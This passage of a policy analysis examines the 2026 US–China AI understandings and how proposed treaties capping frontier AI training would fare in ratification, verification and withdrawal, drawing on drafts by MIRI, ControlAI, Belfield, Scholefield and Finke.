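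| Next steps, after Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails" | More communication and coordination |

The September texts are nearly identical apart from their name for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and kept using its own. The difference could matter in a dispute, because a government that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could say the model involved was not superintelligent. Berkowitz points to a larger gap in that neither side has said what it would have to tell the other.

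The November versions differ much more. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would advance in Shenzhen and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

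In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two leaders, and does not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the warning channel.

The account of the military understanding comes from Bessent, who described it on television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two versions: that humans must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that they must take part before any "major military operation". A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

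VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that eight days after Bessent spoke, neither government had explained how it would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was narrower but firmer, because both governments included it in their official summaries of the leaders' meeting.

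The Shenzhen understanding is the result that best matches public opinion, judging by Jungherr and colleagues' survey. That does not mean the public brought it about, since generals also dislike giving up command and a promise that nobody can check is easy to make. Kerry and colleagues had noted early in 2025 that avoiding accidental conflict from autonomous weapons was the most concrete part of US–China cooperation on AI.

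Organised interests had mixed results. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes a split in Trump's cabinet over chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, like Nvidia, favoured sales to China, while Bessent was more hawkish. On 20 November, Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. He also said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, which the large cloud firms do. Developers who favoured chip controls were closer to getting what they wanted.

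American farmers did well by comparison. Trump said in Shenzhen that he would ask Xi to buy more from them. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought a farm deal could help Trump in agricultural states after his party's losses in the midterms. Farmers had a specific request that Trump could take to Xi, while voters worried about AI had no comparable one.

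Trump seems to have changed his position during the autumn. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails, but on 20 November he announced that he and Xi would set up joint ones, because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ calls this a new move and notes that he was under pressure from growing technology outages at home, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director. The announcement also came less than three weeks after the midterms. The outages, the election and his talk with Xi could each explain the change. The outages and the talk would support the fourth account.

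Wu Xinbo of Fudan University saw no sign that the election had changed Trump's basic approach to China, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). At the press conference where he promised guardrails, Trump also repeated his September statement about winning the race. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its lead.

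Cui's reading, which summarizes the third account, fits nearly everything the two governments did in 2026. They agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans in command, and none of these commitments slows either side down. Putnam's model applies less here because neither president needed a vote to approve them.

### How the four accounts score

In the table, a score of 2 means that an account would have predicted the main result, 1 means that it explains part of the result, and 0 means that it is wrong or adds little.

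| Case | Approval at home | Organised interests and bargaining power | Leaders and rivalry | Changing interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Council of Europe convention | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Summit declarations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| US–China talks, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The totals are too close to show which account is best. If Trump's request for farmers is good evidence for the second account, that account could get a point for the US–China talks and tie with the third. Supporters of the first account could argue that it deserves another point or two because leaders chose declarations expecting trouble with anything that needed a vote. Scoring the accounts after the results are known also makes it easy to be too generous.

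Most of the results were unsurprising, because all four accounts predict that governments will prefer weak commitments at this stage, though for different reasons. Suppose a weak text has a 90 per cent chance under one account and an 80 per cent chance under another. By Bayes's rule, seeing one weak text multiplies the odds in favour of the first account by only 1.125. Four independent cases would multiply them by about 1.6, which is still not much.

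These four cases are not independent either. The United States took part in three of them, and its change of president in January 2025 affected the convention's prospects, the Paris summit and the talks with China. Much of the evidence for the third account comes from that one event.

The worst problem is that governments chose which subjects to negotiate. If the Senate would certainly reject six of ten possible agreements on AI, a president who knows this will negotiate only the other four. A researcher who studied those four would find no vetoes and might conclude that the Senate hardly matters, although its expected opposition had ruled out the other six. Organised interests, or a leader who fears cheating, can also keep a subject off the agenda. Any of these reasons may explain why the agreements reached so far don't include a cap on frontier training.

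A better test would be a proposal for which the accounts imply different outcomes, such as a binding cap that a president wanted and most voters supported but the largest developers fought. Under the first account, the result would depend on what 67 senators would accept. Under the second, the cap would be loose or there would be none at all. Under the third, the result would depend on whether the president trusted China to comply.

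## How the proposed treaties would fare

No government has yet asked its legislature to approve a binding cap on frontier training, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several treaties that would impose one. The same questions apply to each. Who would bear the burden at home, and who would have to approve it? Does the public support measured in polls extend to its actual terms? Would it still suit the parties if one of them gained a lead or changed its view of the risk?

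### What the plans would require

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wrote the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, and defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, the draft bans every new training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors can refuse. Companies may keep running existing models but may not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations. The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train,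 and research on better AI chips.

To make this verifiable, governments would have 120 days to bring every large enough group of AI chips into declared, monitored facilities. The threshold is the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. Other states could join, and those that didn't would have great difficulty buying AI chips.

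The agreement has no end date. A member may leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but during that year it must give up or disable its chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If a former member later moved towards superintelligence, the remaining members could sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them.

*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years and would leave the most advanced research to an international laboratory. Its lead author, Andrea Miotti, had already written a treaty with Akash Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which would impose a worldwide moratorium and borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the treaty's limit is 10^21 operations, a thousandth of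 MIRI's cap, and members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. Sixteen H100 chips could reach it in about 18 hours.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would restrict training only if it looked too dangerous. Developers above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A company could therefore train a larger model than any before it, provided the auditors were satisfied.

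Belfield proposes combining two institutions. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would set safety standards for training runs above roughly 10^26 operations and eventually inspect data centres. Under a separate chip agreement, members would sell large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. A country that broke the rules would lose its chip supply, but could regain it by complying again. Belfield expects the founders to be the United States and its allies, without China, and thinks the institutions could take years or decades to build.

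### Who would pay at home

The MIRI draft would burden far more people than just the leading developers. Chip makers would have to stop designing better chips, and the Executive Council could limit how many they made. Universities with modest clusters would have to move them into monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Many of them would need new jobs, and American and Chinese officials could interview them about what they were doing.

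Chatbot users would notice less at first, because today's models would keep running. But Scher and colleagues warn that once AI systems can do much of the work of developing AI, governments will have to control how people use existing models as well as how companies train new ones. In August 2025 they judged that models were not obviously that capable. A year later Amodei said AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. A treaty signed now might therefore need to include monitoring of ordinary use, which would affect millions of customers.

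Belfield's plan would burden American developers much less. They could keep training models, and he argues that they would welcome one set of international rules in place of a dozen national ones. The main losers would be countries that buy many chips but have weak AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the companies that sell to them. He expects trouble over inspections. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, and owners of data centres could make the same complaint.

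The conditional treaty is harder to judge because nobody would know in advance which company a pause would affect. That uncertainty might weaken opposition before ratification. But once auditors threatened to stop a particular model, its developer would have a strong incentive to fight the decision.

### Who would have to approve

In the United States, the MIRI draft would almost certainly need the votes of two thirds of the Senate, because it restricts military as well as commercial computing. Its cap of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which did not get out of committee. In the earlier example of a training cap, the pivotal senator would accept 10^24 only if she expected developers to reach about 10^30.5 operations without a deal.

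Senators would probably also object to how the Executive Council works. Its members could agree to amend the articles without asking any legislature. A Chinese inspector could refuse to let an American university train a medium-sized model. Yet if American intelligence suspected a secret data centre in China, a surprise inspection would need the Council's unanimous agreement, so China could block it. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries use their own spies and satellites and giving them everything the agreement's technical staff learn. That would help the United States detect cheating but would not get its inspectors into the suspected site.

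The Senate might treat an AI treaty as it treated the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the surprise inspections are modelled. In 1997 it approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 but attached 28 conditions. The following year Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection he thinks may threaten national security. If Congress reserved the same right for AI inspections, China would surely want it too.

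American courts could cause a different kind of involuntary defection by preventing a president from enforcing the research ban he had signed in good faith. The First Amendment protects much scientific publication, and a treaty cannot override the Constitution. Scher and colleagues cite the law that makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. But they note that the law's constitutionality is unsettled, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against the magazine The Progressive before the Supreme Court could rule.

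The draft has no article on ratification or entry into force, though these rules matter a great deal for a cap that depends on two countries. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has still not entered into force. The Kyoto Protocol had a looser rule and took effect without the United States. A training cap would need to require ratification by at least the United States and China, so that neither was bound before the other, but then 34 US senators could block it for every country.

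Belfield's plan could start without a treaty vote, because presidents already have legal power to control chip exports and safety institutes can cooperate through memoranda. Compulsory approval of training runs would still need an act of Congress, as would the conditional treaty's power to pause development. Senators who voted for that power would give a foreign network some influence over when an American agency used it.

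### Whether the polls cover the terms

Most Americans accept a pause on advanced AI when pollsters offer no milder option, but far fewer choose a ban over safety standards, so that support may not extend to the MIRI draft. Pollsters have not asked Americans whether they would accept Chinese inspectors, a ban on some research or air strikes on foreign data centres. Each would probably lower support, and opponents would focus on them.

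The conditional treaty is closer to the independent safety standards that large majorities have said they want. But the people polled were thinking of rules for companies, and few had probably considered what should happen if foreign auditors wanted to pause an American model and American auditors did not.

Belfield's plan suits the large group of Americans who want both safety rules and a lead over China, because it would leave China outside the agreement and short of chips. For the same reason, it does little for anyone whose main fear is an unlimited race between the two countries. In China, the plan would confirm the suspicion that international AI rules are a way to hold the country back, and Chinese respondents already preferred national rules to international ones.

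### If one side pulls ahead or changes its mind

Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its technological lead under their agreement. American companies could still use the better models they had on the day it took effect, but they could not build on them while China caught up in other ways. A president who came to think the danger was exaggerated would have to surrender the country's chips to leave, which would defeat the purpose of leaving, so he would probably break the agreement instead. China would then have to decide whether to attack American data centres or to race.

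As in the race example, restraint would be easiest to maintain if both governments remained very frightened. If one became less afraid, the agreement would depend on threats of force against a nuclear power, which are hard to believe.

Belfield's plan would more easily survive the US government changing its mind, because the United States could loosen the standards and its allies would have little power to object. But the plan depends on keeping control of the chip supply. Belfield accepts that export controls encourage other countries to build their own chip industries, but he thinks China's is years or decades from replacing imports. If China could replace them sooner, the agency would lose the main reward it can offer for good behaviour.

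The conditional treaty adjusts automatically to some changes in governments' beliefs about AI risk. Training continues if test results are reassuring and stops if they are alarming, so a government need not abandon the treaty when it learns something new. But the company in the lead would usually be the first to build a model that failed. The treaty would therefore be most demanding for a country when that country had the most to gain from continuing to train.

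### Treaties that expire

States negotiating other treaties have long been unsure how an agreement would suit them later. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, argued in a 2001 article that this uncertainty is why many agreements run for a limited time. States can try an arrangement, learn who gains from it, and then renegotiate.

One of her cases is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely. West Germany and Italy did not want to give up nuclear weapons permanently before they knew how the treaty would affect their security and nuclear industries. The compromise was a 25-year term, followed by a conference to decide on an extension. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

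A simplified version of the reasoning, with invented numbers, shows how long a term should be. Renegotiating costs k each time, so over a term of T years it costs k/T a year. Meanwhile the treaty fits its members less well as the world changes. If the loss grows by a every year, it averages aT/2. The total is lowest when

T = √(2k / a)

The best term for a treaty is shorter when AI changes quickly and longer when the legislature is hostile. If k is 5 and a is 0.4, the best term is five years. If AI changes four times as fast, it falls to two and a half years. But if each renewal needs another two-thirds vote in the Senate, k may be four times as high, which would double the best term to ten years.

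Governments can reduce this conflict by writing an option to renew into the original treaty. New START, which the Senate approved in 2010, allowed an extension of up to five years. President Biden extended the treaty in 2021 without asking the Senate for another vote.

A trial period is also less useful if nobody can learn from it. After five years without a disaster under a training cap, some officials would say the cap had prevented one, while others would conclude from the same evidence that there had never been any danger.

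### Thresholds that somebody else can change

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, officials would have to lower a cap of 10^24 training operations to about 4 × 10^21 over five years to hold capability steady. Sixteen H100 chips could perform that many operations in three days. Scher and colleagues would restrict research because otherwise inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

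Belfield, by contrast, expects his threshold to rise over time so that it always covers only a few of the largest models. This would limit opposition by keeping the number of affected companies small, but it would let unregulated models become more capable every year.

Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical staff can tighten the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval. If either does, the old thresholds return, even though better algorithms have made them looser than when the two countries signed. The veto protects each country from a rule it dislikes, but it also lets the thresholds weaken whenever the two are deadlocked. A safer clause would lower the thresholds on a fixed schedule unless both countries agreed to stop.

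The Montreal Protocol offers a model for dividing decisions between experts and legislators. Its members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without new ratification, but they must ratify any amendment that adds a new group of chemicals. A similar clause in an AI treaty could let officials change the number of operations but not extend the treaty to, for example, the use of existing models. American courts may still hesitate to enforce such changes. In 2006 a federal appeals court declined to treat certain later decisions by the protocol's members as enforceable law, partly because Congress had never voted on them.

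Tests can also act as triggers, as they would in the conditional treaty, but it is hard to choose a result that both sides would accept. Righetti's example, which Scholefield and colleagues discuss, is a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. A model that can merely answer biology questions might not be dangerous. But convincing trials take time, and a developer could finish training its next model before the results were ready.

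### Paying people to agree

The MIRI draft contains some large side payments, though it does not use that term. AI chip sales between members would normally be allowed, which would end most of the American restrictions on selling chips to China. Beijing has wanted this since 2022, and Nvidia would regain a market. Sales of chip-making equipment would still need the Executive Council's consent. Loosening the restrictions on chips would also give American politicians who favour the existing controls another reason to vote no.

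At home, the government would have to compensate owners if it took their chips, and it might also need to pay researchers to change fields. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. A similar program for AI researchers would be expensive because they can earn far more than those scientists could.

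The technical staff could also exempt activities they considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, from the cap. Exemptions would reduce opposition from those industries, but they would also give other companies a reason to claim that their models qualify.

### Finke on when to lift the limits

Most drafters have written far more about imposing a cap than about ending it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) concentrates on ending it. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a compute cap but some weaker AI powers have not, and asks what should allow the signatories to raise the cap.

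He judges possible conditions by four criteria. A condition is accurate if it is met only when the danger has been dealt with, even though developers will try to meet it without making AI safer. It is verifiable if everyone can see whether it has been met. It preserves sovereignty if a state can still withdraw when its assessment changes. It has precedent if similar conditions have worked before. He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

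| Condition for raising or ending the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
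| Conditions to be agreed later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

None of these does well on every criterion. Progress in safety is the most accurate, but specialists disagree on how to measure it. An absence of incidents is easy to check, but a company or state that wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident.

Finke proposes an agreement that would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke borrows the idea from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study the ozone layer before they knew what limits to adopt, but his limits would apply from the first day.

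A five-year treaty is probably easier to ratify than one without an end date, because a senator who doubted the danger would be approving only five years of limits. The last year could be difficult, though, because if an extension needs everyone's agreement, any party can end the treaty by refusing. As in the Nash example, the state that expected to do best without limits could then demand better terms for staying. Finke himself warns that developers might spend the final years preparing to expand and that lobbyists would know exactly when to apply pressure.

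Members could also leave early after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases that period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train at the limit and starts to build a data centre. Members need to be free to respond before the data centre is ready, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months. If there were no such countries, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

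The reasoning is clear, but it depends on poor monitoring and on construction times that may change. Members that could track chip shipments would see the threat earlier and could accept a longer notice period. A four-month notice period is fairly short by historical standards, at about the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010.

| Agreement | Term | Notice to leave | What happened |
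|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then extended indefinitely | Three months | North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |
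| Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | Twelve months, and loss of chips | Not adopted |
| Finke | Five years, perhaps two more | Four months | Not adopted |

### Easier to approve, easier to leave

An exit clause makes a treaty less risky to approve, but it also lets the other side leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senator values a cap at 3 if it works. She sees a 40 per cent chance that it will turn out badly for her country, a loss of 6 if the country cannot leave. The cap is then worth −0.6 to her, so she votes against it. An exit clause cuts the loss to 2, which raises the cap's value to 1, and she votes for it.

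But the rival can use the clause too. Let r be the chance that it leaves a treaty that would otherwise have worked, and suppose its departure also costs her country 2. She then approves only if

0.6 × (3 − 5r) − 0.8 > 0

The clause meant to win her vote will therefore lose it if she thinks the rival has more than a one-in-three chance of leaving.

The United States makes this problem worse because it can leave a treaty much more easily than it can join one. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on his own authority, and a court dismissed the lawsuit that members of Congress brought in response. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that they can count on an American commitment only until the next election, plus the notice period for withdrawal.

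Congress can limit a president's power to leave a treaty. In 2023 it passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Senators could demand the same protection for a training cap. This would make the American commitment more believable to China, but it would also make leaving harder, and some of the doubtful senators whose votes the treaty needs see the option to leave as a safeguard.

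### What the drafters say about politics

Critics can fairly complain that these plans cover how a treaty would work in much more detail than how to get it through a legislature. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist, but reply that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to make leaders act once they understand it, and that a text should be ready when they do. Their reply assumes that interests can change, and then depends on two leaders making the decisive choices. The public's interests have arguably begun to change, since most Americans now worry about AI threatening human survival, but that has not persuaded President Trump to accept international control.

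Their other reply is that governments can build up to the agreement in stages, starting with a joint declaration and limited disclosures, then setting up secure channels between officials and giving each other notice of large training runs, and only later negotiating a cap. The warning channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026 resembles one of these steps. But each early stage requires only small concessions from the two governments, while the cap would require large ones, so success in the early stages is weak evidence that they would agree to a cap.

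Belfield makes a similar case for gradual change, but relies more on bargaining power than persuasion. He expected countries to join because they wanted chips, and companies to accept common rules because these were cheaper than conflicting ones. He also expected each step to create pressure for the next. Some of the early steps he was counting on, including the American reporting rule and the risk thresholds promised in Seoul, have since fallen through.

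Scholefield and colleagues propose combining measures that governments could adopt now with a structure that can change as research improves. Their proposal is closest to the first view because it starts from what legislatures might already accept. It also assumes that evidence from tests will persuade reluctant governments, which is consistent with the fourth view.

Finke mostly sets the problem aside. He assumes that signatories already fear AI as their predecessors feared nuclear war, which lets him ask how to end a cap without explaining how states came to adopt it. But he thinks expert opinion will converge as the risks become clearer, and he proposes surveying specialists in the United States and China to find where they already agree.

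ControlAI has lobbied legislators directly, and by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The other plans lack this kind of organised support, but British companies train few of the models that a cap would stop.
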